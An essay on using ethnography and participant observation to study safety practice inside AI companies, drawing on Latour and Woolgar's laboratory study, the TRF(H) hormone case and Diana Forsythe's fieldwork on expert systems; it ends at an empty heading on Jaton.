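# Ethnography and participant observation in the study of safety practice at AI labs

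## What ethnography is, and why safety work in AI companies is hard to see

Ethnography is the study of a group through long, direct contact with its daily life, written up as an interpretive account. Anthropologists developed it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mostly to study peoples far from home, and sociologists later used it in hospitals, factories, laboratories and offices. Its main technique is participant observation, in which the researcher watches a group while taking some part in its work, and takes field notes on what happens. At a company that builds AI systems, an ethnographer could learn what staff do to find, judge and reduce risks (their safety practice), as distinct from what the company's policies prescribe.

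Most of what outsiders know about safety work in AI companies comes from interviews, surveys and documents the companies publish. Independent researchers seem to have published very little long-term fieldwork, and possibly none, from inside the safety teams of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The nearest evidence comes from scientific laboratories, hazardous industries and less closed technology firms, and it applies only partly to frontier AI companies.

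### The vocabulary of fieldwork

A field site is the place or group an ethnographer studies. *Participant Observation as a Data Collection Method* (Kawulich, 2005) describes how Frank Hamilton Cushing spent four and a half years with the Zuni people from about 1879, learned their language and joined their priesthood. Critics said Cushing had "gone native", meaning he had lost the distance he needed to write about the Zuni analytically. Beatrice Potter Webb studied poor neighbourhoods in her own country, taking jobs in 1888 as a rent collector and as a sweatshop seamstress. In a company, the field site might be one team, a weekly meeting, a chat channel, or all of these.

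Classic fieldwork lasts months or years, although, according to *Combining ethnography and conversation analysis to explore interaction in dementia care settings*, short or intermittent visits are now common in health research. Length matters partly because of reactivity, the change in people's behaviour that observation itself causes. A long stay reduces it, on the usual argument, because people get used to the visitor and start to include them in things they would hide from a stranger. (One sociologist whom Kawulich cites gives a rule for when to leave: once members begin asking the observer how the group is doing.)

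Informants are the members who explain a group to the researcher, and relying on them can introduce errors. The standard example is Margaret Mead's account of adolescent girls in Samoa. Derek Freeman later argued that her informants had told her what they wanted her to believe. Fieldworkers also tend to pick informants who resemble themselves, or who are leaders or misfits. A press officer at an AI company would describe it very differently from an engineer who is about to leave.

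Researchers write field notes, ideally on the same day, recording who was present, what they did and what words they used. They then code the notes by attaching short labels to passages, such as "result explained away", and compare the passages that share a label. A codebook lists the labels and their meanings. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure on interviews. The first author drafted a codebook from the research questions, two others refined it by coding independently, and the whole team agreed on the final themes.

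Coding field notes cannot make up for what the observer chose not to watch. Kawulich reports a comparison in which anthropologists had collected more data on politics and religion, which took up under 3% of the studied people's time, than on eating and sleeping, which took up over 60%. An observer at an AI company would be similarly drawn to an argument on launch day over an afternoon when someone reruns a test.

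Ethnographers aim to write what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called thick description. *Ethnographic methods for process evaluations of complex health behaviour interventions* explains that interpretation makes a description thick, not the amount of detail. Suppose a team leader types "fine to ship" under a colleague's question. A thin description would give the words and the time, while a thick one might add that everyone on the team reads the phrase as closing the discussion, and that the colleague had raised the same question twice before. Such interpretations can be wrong, so the reader needs to know how the observer reached them.

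Researchers choose how much to take part, and that choice affects what they can find out. The encyclopedia entry *Observation, Participant* lists four roles that the sociologists Raymond Gold and Buford Junker set out around 1960: complete participant, participant as observer, observer as participant, and complete observer. In an AI company, a complete participant would be an employee whose colleagues don't know about the research. A participant as observer would also work there, but openly as a researcher. An observer as participant would be a known visitor who comes for a few meetings and conversations, and a complete observer would watch without interacting with anyone. Secrecy raises ethical problems, and it also limits the research because a hidden researcher can't go around asking research questions. A known researcher can ask, but people may withhold things. An employee probably sees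 the most, but has a salary at risk and is bound by a confidentiality agreement.

A researcher's role can also fall between observing and taking part. *Professional conceptualisation and accomplishment of patient safety in mental healthcare*, a plan for fieldwork on wards, gives the researcher a "peripheral member" role. Everyone knows who the researcher is, and the researcher mostly watches but also makes coffee and helps set up rooms.

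### Ethnography and interview studies

Becker (1958), in *Problems Of Inference And Proof*, already remarked that there was little agreement on what "participant observation" referred to. People now more often confuse an ethnography with a set of interviews. An interviewer hears what people say about their work, at a time they have set aside for talking. An ethnographer also interviews people, but often on the spot and about something both people have just seen.

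Some researchers think a study can be called ethnography without observation. *The Ethnographic Interview* (Trundle, Gardner and Phillips, 2024) quotes a much-cited methods text that warns against the drift towards interview-only research under an ethnographic label, but argues that an interview is ethnographic if the interviewer brings the right disposition, including humility, attention to setting and a readiness to abandon the original question. Practice in their own field has moved that way. They cite a review of ethnographic articles in medical anthropology and health science journals in which, on average, 44% of the projects used no participant observation. They also have decent reasons for their view, since hospitals cannot always admit an observer, grants are short, and the ideal of uninterrupted years in the field excludes people with caring responsibilities.

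That may be a reasonable trade-off in health research, where a patient is the best authority on living with an illness, but it gives up too much in the study of safety, because members of a safety team cannot tell an interviewer about a warning they have stopped noticing. By observing, a researcher can also learn about events that informants think it impolitic to describe, and can check the descriptions they do give. Trundle and colleagues caution that researchers, including observers, should treat a mismatch between words and deeds as a reason to ask why some things are "doable but not sayable", and not just as an inaccuracy to correct. But an interviewer who has never seen the deeds will have trouble spotting the mismatch. Many papers on AI companies that use the word "ethnographic" are interview studies in this sense, though readers have to check the methods section to find out.

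### What safety practice consists of

Outsiders most want to know about four activities in safety practice: testing a model before release, deciding whether a result counts as a warning, raising objections or responding to them, and deciding whether to approve the launch, delay it or attach conditions.

The published rules mainly concern the second and fourth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro as co-author) describes the safety frameworks of frontier developers as conditional. The frameworks name a few dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control) and set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger action by the company. The rule applies only once someone has judged that a model has reached the threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at a worrying task in three runs out of ten. Someone has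 to judge whether the task was too easy, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, and whether three out of ten counts as a pass. A published evaluation may give the score and the verdict, but an observer in the room could also note which explanations people tried first, who needed convincing, and when somebody mentioned the deadline.

Objections are hard to trace from outside the company. A formal complaint leaves a record, but a remark to a manager over lunch usually does not, and neither does an objection that an engineer decides not to raise.

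Outsiders can learn something about launches from practitioners' testimony. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed research on "responsible AI", the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. In many of the studies, practitioners described pushback from leadership when such work would cost money or delay a release. The reviewers want companies to build the work into launch gates, the checks a product must pass before release, and to give staff clear routes for escalating concerns. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in third parties to assess risks before deployment, which gives a few outsiders a view of the testing stage. They add that when a company commissions such work, it chooses which assessments to run and controls the terms.

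They also worry more broadly that committees, forms and job titles may multiply without changing what a company builds or releases. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between formal policy and daily work. Nobody can detect this gap by reading the policy alone. Employees can describe it if they see it and feel free to talk. Otherwise, somebody has to compare the paperwork with the actual work.

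### How seldom researchers watch it

Deng and colleagues also offer the fullest count of the methods researchers have used to study this work. They collected 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average. Surveys appeared in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people work and asks about their tasks as they do them, and two reported controlled experiments.

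The reviewers do not give a separate figure for ethnographies, though they name them among the methods they accepted. Their list includes *Hiring algorithms: An ethnography of fairness in practice* and a field study of corporate data science by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson. Subtracting the counts for other methods from the total would not give the number of ethnographies, because papers often combine methods (18 of the workshop papers also used interviews). The reviewers' keyword search may also have missed some fieldwork, because it looked for abstracts containing "empirical", "qualitative", "quantitative", "interview" or "survey", but not "ethnography", though they also started from 45 papers they already knew and followed citations outwards. The three contextual inquiries are therefore not a count of ethnographies, and the true number is unknown, though on this evidence probably small.

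The review's main finding is that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, which more than 120 of its 161 papers mention. This is strong as testimony, because people in many firms told similar stories over six years. It is much weaker as evidence of how any particular release decision went, since hardly any of the researchers were present at one. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, and the reviewers say it is unclear whether the findings hold for the makers of large generative models. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places for future research and call for longitudinal and ethnographic work, but concede that access is a serious constraint. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well and have a stake in it.

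Few technical papers on AI safety study people. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, 0.4% were audits, and about 1.1%, or some two dozen, were human studies. Among the ethics papers, 10.5% were human studies.

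These percentages have several limits. The models read only titles and abstracts, and the definition of safety was deliberately narrow. The sample of ten conferences leaves out journals and the main human-computer interaction conferences, where much workplace research appears. Any study of people, including chatbot users, counts as a "human study", so research on safety staff makes up at most part of the 1.1%, and possibly none of it.

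To find the reasons, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research on how AI affects people, so the answers apply only indirectly to the study of safety teams. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time the biggest obstacle (2.6), followed by funding (2.3) and access to participants (1.8). One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another lost a grant and could not run a study estimated to cost $300,000. A third said that fieldwork depends on partnerships and might take ten times as long for a smaller study.

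Technical researchers also showed a weaker preference for human methods over computational ones than social scientists did. Yet the respondents as a group wanted to do field studies more than laboratory studies, which was the only significant preference between types of human research. The respondents came largely through one conference and only seven of the 93 worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of how people inside the companies feel. The questionnaire also asked respondents to rate four methods for studying the risk that misaligned AI might cause human extinction. One was interviews about worrying behaviour with teams that had deployed powerful systems, but none involved watching such a team at work.

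Existing fieldwork varies so much that readers can infer little from the label "ethnography" about its value as evidence on safety. The label can cover both *Laboratory Life*, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's classic account of a biology laboratory, and a few days of visits to a start-up. For each study, it helps to ask first whether the observer saw the test itself, saw the meeting about the result, or only heard people recall them. It also helps to ask about the terms of access. Access is the permission and trust that let a researcher see people, meetings, documents and systems. Someone inside has to grant it, often in return for something, so it matters who paid, what the observer signed, and whether the host could read or block the text. Such terms can lead to capture, in which an observer's questions, judgment or publications bend towards the organisation's interests. The last question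 is who could use the findings. A scholar may publish years later and disguise the company's name, which does not help a regulator who must act on a particular firm. An inspector with a duty to report may see less but can get a launch stopped.

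## Latour and Woolgar at the Salk Institute

In October 1975 Bruno Latour, a young French philosopher, moved into an office in a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. By his own account he knew no science and spoke poor English. Roger Guillemin ran the laboratory, which studied the substances through which the brain controls the body's glands, and Latour stayed for twenty-one months. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, turned this fieldwork into the best-known laboratory study, an ethnography of a research laboratory that follows how people produce results day by day. (Steve Woolgar, an English sociologist, joined Latour for the writing.)

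Latour's access was unusually good. He had a desk close to the benches, free entry to most discussions, access to all the laboratory's archives, and a part-time job as a technician. He took notes openly, showed his drafts to the scientists and discussed them in seminars. He also collected every paper the laboratory produced, along with drafts, letters, memoranda and data sheets, and formally interviewed all its members and some scientists elsewhere. The Salk Institute paid part of the cost, its founder Jonas Salk wrote the introduction, and Latour and Woolgar left out anecdotes that they thought might have social or political repercussions. Readers should know these facts, though they don't prove that the hosts shaped the findings.

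### From rats to a curve

Technicians worked at benches in one half of the laboratory, while the scientists with doctorates mostly read, wrote and telephoned in offices in the other. About twenty-five people spent some $1.5 million a year and produced forty papers, so Latour tried viewing the laboratory as an odd factory that produced papers.

Latour followed the tests from the benches to the offices. A technician injected a rat and drew a sample, which a colleague emptied into a numbered tube. Over several days they added other liquids to rows of such tubes, shook them and refrigerated them. A counting machine then printed a sheet of figures, and someone threw the tubes away, although they had taken a week's work and several hundred dollars to produce. A computer condensed the figures, a technician plotted them as a single curve, and the scientists in the offices remarked on a peak. A few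 days later, a tidier version of the curve went to a journal.

Latour and Woolgar call such an arrangement an inscription device, meaning any apparatus, or set of apparatus, that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram that someone in the offices can use in an argument. One whole biological test counted as a single device, although it took five people three weeks and filled several rooms. A centrifuge is not an inscription device, because it only turns matter into other matter. Nor is the counting machine by itself, because nobody uses its raw sheet in an argument.

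Once the curve exists, people talk about it as if it came directly from the substance. They stop mentioning the rats, the tubes and the technician's skill, unless somebody wants to challenge the result. Something similar presumably happens when an AI company tests a model. One person writes the tasks, another decides how to score them, the model generates thousands of answers, and the people in the launch meeting see the result as a percentage.

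The scientists were angry that Latour had portrayed them as compulsive writers. They objected that they wrote *about* something, hormones, and that he had left this out. They had a point, and he went back to the papers to see how the scientists got claims about hormones accepted.

### How a claim loses its qualifiers

Latour could not follow the content of the papers, so he sorted their sentences by grammar into five types, ranging from guesses to things nobody bothers to write down.

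| Type | Form | Example from the laboratory or its literature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | A colleague has suggested that one brain region in goldfish holds back a hormone |
| 2 | Claim, with a remark on how good the evidence is | Two nitrogen atoms "seem" to play different roles in two hormones |
| 3 | Assertion, with a reference or a remark on who holds it | People "generally assume" that certain nerve cells make oxytocin |
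| 4 | Plain assertion, as in a textbook | Certain proteins bind to RNA soon after the cell starts copying it |
| 5 | Unspoken, because everyone knows it | What a "grid test" on drugged rats is, until a newcomer asks |

Latour and Woolgar use "modalities" for the qualifying phrases, which are statements about other statements. In their account, much of a laboratory's work is getting other people to drop them. Scientists also add them to unqualified claims. One scientist was describing a test in which something had apparently blocked a hormone called LH. A colleague objected that melatonin inhibits LH, so they might simply be measuring melatonin. His objection cast doubt on an assumption that nobody had voiced. The first speaker replied by doubting the melatonin data.

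This happens more slowly in print. Latour and Woolgar traced one of the laboratory's papers, on a synthetic hormone's effect in rats, through 53 later papers that cited it. Thirty-one repeated its conclusion as fact, four added confirming data, and one raised doubts about a test.

The scheme is cruder than the table suggests. A reference can make a sentence look better supported, or it can remind readers that a particular person made the claim and might be wrong. Latour and Woolgar admit that an analyst has to know the context to tell which, so the five types are more useful for prompting questions than for measurement.

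Latour and Woolgar's study raises useful questions about safety work. Suppose testers write that they failed to draw out a dangerous ability in two weeks, using one method. A manager summarises this as "tests found no such ability", and a colleague's slide reads "the model lacks this ability". This can happen without either of them meaning to mislead. Someone who has only the slide can't tell that the testing lasted two weeks, but an observer who had collected the drafts could say who removed that detail and whether anybody objected.

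### The case of TRF(H)

The book's most detailed example is a hormone that Guillemin's group called TRF, for thyrotropin releasing factor, and a rival group under Andrew Schally called TRH, for thyrotropin releasing hormone. The brain uses it to make the pituitary gland release thyrotropin, which acts on the thyroid. Latour did not observe the research on it, which ended six years before he arrived. The account is based on published papers, both groups' archives and fifteen interviews.

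By 1962 specialists agreed that the brain controlled thyrotropin, but they did not know through what substance. Schibuzawa in Japan and Schreiber in Czechoslovakia had each reported extracting it, and had published the amino acids it contained. (Amino acids are the building blocks of proteins and of the shorter chains called peptides.)

Physiologists had been content to study the effects of partly purified brain extract. Guillemin then changed the task to finding the chemical structure, whatever it took. In a 1963 review, he set out fourteen criteria that anyone claiming a new releasing factor had to meet. Meeting them required careful statistics, tests to rule out known hormones, a team with several kinds of expertise, and eventually brain tissue from millions of slaughtered animals.

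Most competitors dropped out. Critics went through Schibuzawa's papers word by word, other laboratories reported no activity in his samples, and he left research. Schreiber, according to a colleague, could not get enough brains and had to wait half a year for radioactive iodine from England. A chemist who worked with the physiologist Geoffrey Harris in England gave up because he knew how much American laboratories could spend. Latour and Woolgar remark that Schibuzawa's claims, except those about the amino acids, turned out to be right ten years later, and that the definition of a proof had changed in the meantime.

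There were also ordinary reasons for demanding stronger proof. Guillemin explained that nobody could deduce the amino acids of a substance that nobody had isolated, and the published lists were in fact wrong. The field had also seen many false alarms, and laboratories had been trying since 1954 to identify another supposed brain factor, CRF, without success. The case shows that meeting a standard of proof takes resources, which can determine who takes part, but it doesn't show that the new standard was arbitrary. The same problem arises with any AI safety test that only a company with the model and the computing power can run.

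The remaining groups still made mistakes under the stricter standard. In 1966 Guillemin's group found that enzymes that normally break up peptides left their extract active, and suggested that TRF might not be a simple peptide. Schally's group found three amino acids in equal proportions, making up 30% of the weight of their sample. Schally trusted Guillemin's suggestion over his own figures. He ordered eight synthetic compounds of the three amino acids, found that none worked, and concluded that the other 70% must be essential. Latour and Woolgar say that he would have found the structure in 1966 if he had not believed Guillemin. That seems too confident, because the unmodified chains really were inactive, and the right one needs chemical changes at both ends to work.

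By the end of 1968 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, wanted to know what was going wrong. The groups had to report at a meeting in Tucson in January 1969, under threat of losing their money. Guillemin's chemist, Burgus, announced there that the same three amino acids made up 80% of a new, purer sample. Schally could now present his 1966 paper as the first report of the right answer.

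Burgus and colleagues made all six possible orders of the three amino acids. None worked until they chemically altered one end, and then exactly one did. A further change at the other end made it very similar to the natural hormone. But in mid-1969 they wrote that the natural hormone was *not* this compound, because the two still behaved slightly differently in chromatography, which separates substances by how far they travel through a material. Schally's group soon declared them identical, and the two groups were still arguing about priority years later. Burgus wanted evidence from a mass spectrometer, which gives information about a molecule's atomic structure and so makes a match much harder to explain as coincidence. It took months to make the sample volatile enough for the machine. In September 1969 he obtained a spectrum of the natural hormone that nobody in the field could interpret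 as significantly different from that of the synthetic one.

After that, chemists stopped writing that TRF was *like* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 and wrote that it *is* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2. Other laboratories could order the white powder from a chemical company and use it in their own experiments, with no interest in the years of argument behind it. They cited its discoverers less and less.

Latour and Woolgar disclose in a note that they followed the version of the Californian group, which hosted Latour, more closely where the groups disagreed about the chronology.

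### Credit and credibility

When Latour asked scientists why they had chosen their problems, many answered like investors. One said that an instrument could bring in ten papers a year. Another, who was leaving research to teach, calculated that the papers due out over the next year would help him return, and that waiting a year longer would ruin his chances.

The scientists often complained about who got credit for what, but none of twenty interviewees named credit as a reason for joining the laboratory or for choosing a topic or method. Latour and Woolgar therefore distinguish credit as a reward (prizes, citations, thanks) from credibility, the standing that leads colleagues to believe a scientist and funders to pay for the next project.

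Credibility moves in a cycle. Scientists use data to support an argument in a paper, and their reputation rises when colleagues read the paper and rely on it. Reputation helps win grants, which pay for the equipment and staff that produce the next data. Scientists value each gain largely for what it makes possible at the next step. Guillemin's earlier achievements helped persuade American agencies to fund his expensive search, and in a 1965 application for $100,000 to buy brain tissue he pointed to the money and effort already put into the programme. Technicians mostly stay outside the cycle, earning a wage while their skilled work produces data that others publish.

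Latour also heard a scientist, whom he calls Nathan, give two different reasons for the same check. Nathan told a technician to run a double check because otherwise people could attack the numbers in their paper. When Latour later asked about it, Nathan said that in science you should always be overcautious. An interviewer would have heard only the second reason. The first suggests that scientists check about as much as they expect their critics to demand. If so, a company may check less when it does not publish a safety result or when outsiders cannot repeat the test. Colleagues inside the company might also be demanding critics, and fieldwork could find out whether they are.

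### Other laboratories

All this comes from one laboratory, and Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, asks what justifies generalising from it. The early fieldworkers knew about this problem. Karin Knorr Cetina, who observed a government-financed research centre in Berkeley from October 1976 to October 1977, reminded readers that although she would write about "science" in general, she had watched a handful of scientists working on one problem.

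Knorr Cetina relied on one scientist as her main informant and studied choices of method and material. She argued that these depended heavily on local circumstances, which scientists then left out of the finished paper. Michael Lynch, who did fieldwork in a neuroscience laboratory in 1975 and 1976, studied how people at an electron microscope made things visible and agreed on what they were seeing. He stayed close to the scientists' own reasoning, whereas Latour tried to make such reasoning look strange. Sharon Traweek's 1988 book compares high-energy physicists at accelerators in California and Japan, and describes how newcomers are trained, what careers they can expect and what they learn to value. In an AI company, Lynch's approach would suit a study of how testers decide that an odd output is a glitch, and Traweek's would suit a study of what new employees learn is worth raising.

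Havstad also tried to replicate the original study at the Salk Institute more than three decades later, in a laboratory that worked more on genetics, and reports a remarkable degree of agreement. This makes it less likely that Latour's findings were peculiar to him or to the 1970s. But both laboratories were at the same institute and studied hormones, so the result is weak evidence about a company that has products to launch.

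### Objections and replies

Latour's pose as a visitor to a foreign tribe has drawn much criticism. No adult enters a laboratory knowing nothing about science, so the pose can look like a literary trick. Latour and Woolgar concede that a total newcomer is impossible in practice and that "the observer" in their second chapter is a fictional character. They defend the pose as a protection against going native, and compare it to an anthropologist's refusal to defer to a sorcerer's knowledge. In *Postmodern?*, Latour later called his own expression "anthropology of science" confusing and clumsily coined.

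A more serious problem is that an observer who doesn't know the field can't tell good work from bad. Latour could record that Burgus trusted the mass spectrometer, but only a chemist could judge whether Burgus was right to trust it. This matters little in a study of how scientists come to agree. But readers of a safety study also want to know whether the test was any good, so the observer has to learn the technical work or collaborate with someone who knows it.

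The longest dispute is about the step from saying that people made a fact in a laboratory to saying that the fact is a construction. Latour and Woolgar insist that they are not calling facts unreal, and that the hormone TRF is a solid fact. But they also write that "the bioassay constitutes the construction of the substance", and that without such a test nobody could say that the substance existed. A realist would answer that chemists constructed the tests, the statements and the agreement, but that sheep were making the hormone before chemists did any of this.

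Latour and Woolgar reply that before late 1969 nobody could settle the argument by appealing to TRF's true structure, because the structure was what was in dispute. A historian who explains the outcome by saying that TRF really had this structure therefore assumes the conclusion. If critics point out that the fact also holds outside the laboratory, Latour and Woolgar answer that it holds where people have set up the same materials and tests, much as trains run where somebody has laid rails.

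The first part is sound advice for fieldworkers, who should ask the same questions about accepted and rejected results. But the molecule could still have played a part. Inactive chains and mismatched traces held back everyone in the field, including people who badly wanted to finish. In 1979 Latour and Woolgar thought TRF might still prove to be an artefact, but today it is an ordinary textbook hormone. In *Do You Believe in Reality*, Latour rejects the charge of denying reality and says that science studies has "added reality to science" by describing real scientists with their instruments instead of the lifeless ones philosophers described.

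The first edition's subtitle was *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*. Latour and Woolgar dropped the word "social" from the second edition, published in 1986, and argued in a postscript that a word which applies to everything in a laboratory no longer distinguishes anything. They had refused from the start to divide laboratory life into social and technical parts, and had never meant that friendships or politics decided the chemistry. The change removed that misunderstanding but kept "construction", the word realists object to.

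Other critics complain that the study neglects what happens outside the laboratory, though its own material shows that outside forces mattered. Examples include the threat from the National Institutes of Health and a claim by one of Schreiber's colleagues that the communist government in Prague disapproved of hormone research. Guillemin dismissed that claim as an excuse for having "missed the boat". Latour (1999) tried to answer the critics' objection with the case of Pasteur's laboratory in 1881. He asked readers to suspend their belief in any real difference between small and large actors, and argued that a laboratory can itself become a large actor when farmers and officials come to depend on it. This argument works well for Pasteur but is less useful for understanding a safety team whose budget and deadlines somebody else sets.

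### The method without the philosophy

Latour's method does not depend on a theory of what facts are. A researcher who is sure that hormones exist whether or not anyone tests for them could still have done everything he did in those twenty-one months. The observer gets a place near the work, follows a result from the bench to its published form, and keeps every version along the way. The observer also notes which qualifiers disappear and who removes them, what it would take to challenge the result, and how people's explanations to each other differ from the ones they give visitors.

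Jonas Salk wrote in his introduction to *Laboratory Life* that he doubted the book's thesis and that many details of his own work did not fit it. But the study had convinced him that scientists should encourage this kind of direct observation, and he expected many institutes to take on an in-house philosopher or sociologist. Other ethnographers later used the method in new fields. Diana Forsythe and Florian Jaton, for example, used it in artificial intelligence research labs.

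## Forsythe and Jaton in artificial intelligence research labs

Diana Forsythe, an American anthropologist, studied migration in the Orkney Islands and German identity before turning to computer scientists. According to the Quaker magazine Western Friend, she returned to Stanford as a visiting scholar in 1986 and held a fellowship in its Knowledge Systems Laboratory in 1987-88. Her laboratory moved to Pittsburgh in 1988 under its head, Bruce Buchanan. She was still working with him there in the mid-1990s, in the university's computer science department, and she also did fieldwork in other academic laboratories. She drowned in 1997 while hiking in Alaska, and colleagues gathered her papers into a book, *Studying Those Who Study Us*.

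### What experts could say

The laboratories built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist. A medical system might contain hundreds of rules linking symptoms to diseases. Researchers first had to get these rules from the specialist, a step they called knowledge acquisition. Roy describes the usual procedure in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay for an MIT course. A "knowledge engineer", often a graduate student, interviewed a specialist face to face about how they reached conclusions, then turned the answers into rules.

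Forsythe thought this procedure lost much of what experts know. The engineers treated knowledge as something in an expert's head that a novice lacks. In an interview, they could collect only what the expert was aware of and could put into words. They did not watch the expert at work, so they could not compare the description with the practice, and they usually relied on one expert to represent a whole field. They also missed knowledge that belongs to a workplace more than to any one person. For example, a doctor explaining how she chooses a drug might not think to mention that a nurse always warns her which patients stop taking their tablets.

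The sociologist Susan Leigh Star had argued that computer scientists "delete the social", meaning that they attend to the technical side of a problem and ignore the people and relationships around it. Forsythe extended the argument to culture. She argued that the engineers left out of their rules whatever the expert knew from living and working among other people. They also left out their own role in choosing what to ask and how to interpret the answers. The finished rules looked like plain facts about medicine, much as the curve in Guillemin's laboratory seemed to come straight from the hormone.

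*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) recounts from Forsythe's book that the engineers described their own days in a similar way. They used the word "work" only for building systems, not for meetings, grant applications or interviews with experts. The women who worked as secretaries and administrators did not count as members of "the lab" either. Widder interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023 and found a similar attitude to ethics paperwork, which many saw as a chore to finish before a release. One engineer, the only woman on her team, said that she had worked out the release steps once and colleagues had left them to her ever since. However, Widder read the interviews with Forsythe's book in mind and did not observe how the technologists spent their days.

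Expert systems were known for failing abruptly on problems slightly outside the range their builders had planned for. Builders called this the "knowledge cliff" and considered it a purely technical problem. Forsythe argued that the interviews and the builders' unspoken assumptions were part of the cause. This is plausible, but fieldwork could not show how much they contributed. Measuring that would have required building the same system twice, once from interviews and once from observation.

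Roy thinks Forsythe blamed the engineers for a limit of their tools, since people who can store knowledge only as rules will come to think of knowledge as rules. In 1993, Davis and colleagues, who also worked in AI, wrote that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and has to leave something out, so not everyone in the field shared the view of Forsythe's informants. Roy is probably right about the tools, but they don't explain why the engineers relied on interviews and never checked them against what experts did.

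Forsythe published her account of the engineers in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1993. James Fleck disputed it in the same journal the following year, in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied with "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology". STS is science and technology studies, the field that grew up around work like *Laboratory Life*. As her title suggests, she saw the dispute as partly about how that field understood anthropology, her own discipline. A reader's summary of her book *Studying Those Who Study Us* on AcaWiki describes Forsythe in this exchange as "an unabashedly critical scholar" and remarks that Fleck's claims about her writing might seem to have driven her later papers.

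Forsythe wrote that the engineers had a poor understanding of knowledge, whereas Latour had avoided judging whether the hormone researchers were doing good work. Her criticism needs a defence, because a fieldworker who judges may mistake a difference between two disciplines for an error by one of them. The best evidence that the engineers' approach caused practical trouble comes from a project she took part in herself.

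### The migraine system

*An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore, Forsythe and colleagues, 1995) describes a program for people with migraine. Before an appointment, the patient answers about 50 questions on a screen, and the program prints a summary for the doctor. The doctor or a nurse then enters the diagnosis and the prescription. The program uses these and the patient's answers to write an information sheet in everyday language. Patients can click on highlighted phrases or pick questions from menus to learn more.

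The team spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven neurology sites around Pittsburgh. They observed 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and taped 36 of the encounters. Outside the clinic, they also interviewed four men and eight women with migraine, for a little over an hour each.

Migraine patients most wanted to know whether they had a brain tumour or had suffered a stroke. Several interviewees said that during a bad attack they feared this one might kill them, although they had survived all the others. They tended not to mention the fear to their doctors. Patients cared least about textbook information on the physiology of migraine and the drugs for it. The team had expected them to want this information, and neurologists had told the team the same.

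The team was also wrong to assume that patients knew little about their condition. Neurologists had agreed with this assumption, and the team had planned a conventional tutoring program because of it. Patients knew a great deal about their own attacks from experience, but they needed help connecting that knowledge with what doctors told them.

So the team changed the design to make the information sheet address the fear of a fatal illness for every user, whether or not the patient had raised it, before giving the drug instructions. The team also compiled 166 questions that patients had asked or implied, and noted their wording. Neurologists, for example, sort migraine drugs into prophylactic, abortive and analgesic ones, terms that patients generally don't use.

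This is unusually clear evidence for the value of observation, because the team had stated what they expected and the fieldwork contradicted it. The neurologists sincerely misjudged their patients, and a knowledge engineer who had interviewed only them would have built their mistake into the program. However, twelve interviews are a small basis for a general ranking of patients' worries, and Buchanan and colleagues call the ranking a hypothesis.

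Forsythe gave a harsher account of the same project in her own paper, "New Bottles, Old Wine". Tom Ferguson, a doctor and friend of hers who wrote about health information for patients, summarises it in *Necessary Reading*. The team included two physicians from the migraine clinic but no nurses, although nurses spent more time with patients and had more experience of teaching them. Four team members who were not physicians had migraine. They told Forsythe privately about their pain and fear and how little medicine had helped, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and never contradicted the physicians, neither of whom had migraine.

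According to Ferguson's summary, the builders also excluded the possibility that many women's migraines were related to domestic violence, although the fieldworkers' interviews suggested it. The early interviews included only eight women, too few to show how common this was, but they gave the team a reason to ask about it. Patients asked questions by clicking on phrases and menus, so they could not raise a subject the builders had left out. One sample summary printed for a doctor lists "emotional stress" as the patient's only trigger, with nothing about its cause.

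Those four colleagues had relevant knowledge and disagreed with the people in charge of the medical content, but they kept quiet. Anyone studying a safety team would want to know about this kind of silence. Forsythe knew of it only because she had both sat in the meetings and talked to the same people privately.

### An anthropologist among colleagues

Forsythe could do this because she was one of the team, but her position also made her vulnerable. Anthropologists had traditionally studied people who had less power than they did and were unlikely to read the result. According to AcaWiki, those who studied technical fields had less power than their informants and depended on them socially. Forsythe's informants were her colleagues and co-authors, and they could read what she published. She was also doing research "in My Parents' Field", to quote the title of one of her essays.

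The joint paper lists five design lessons from the fieldwork, and none of them mentions the absence of nurses, the silence in meetings or domestic violence. This doesn't prove that anyone asked Forsythe to leave these things out, since the analysis was still under way and the paper was meant for people who build medical software. But someone who read only the joint paper would think observation had corrected the builders' assumptions, and would need Forsythe's own paper to learn which ones remained. An observer who needs the host's agreement for every publication may never be able to publish a paper like Forsythe's own.

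As ethnography gained acceptance, computer scientists and physicians began to use it themselves, and Forsythe objected to how they did it in essays such as "It's Just a Matter of Common Sense". They apparently tended to think anyone could do fieldwork by going along and looking. The migraine project is a good argument against this, because the neurologists had been looking at patients for years without noticing what the fieldwork found.

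### Jaton and the making of a ground truth

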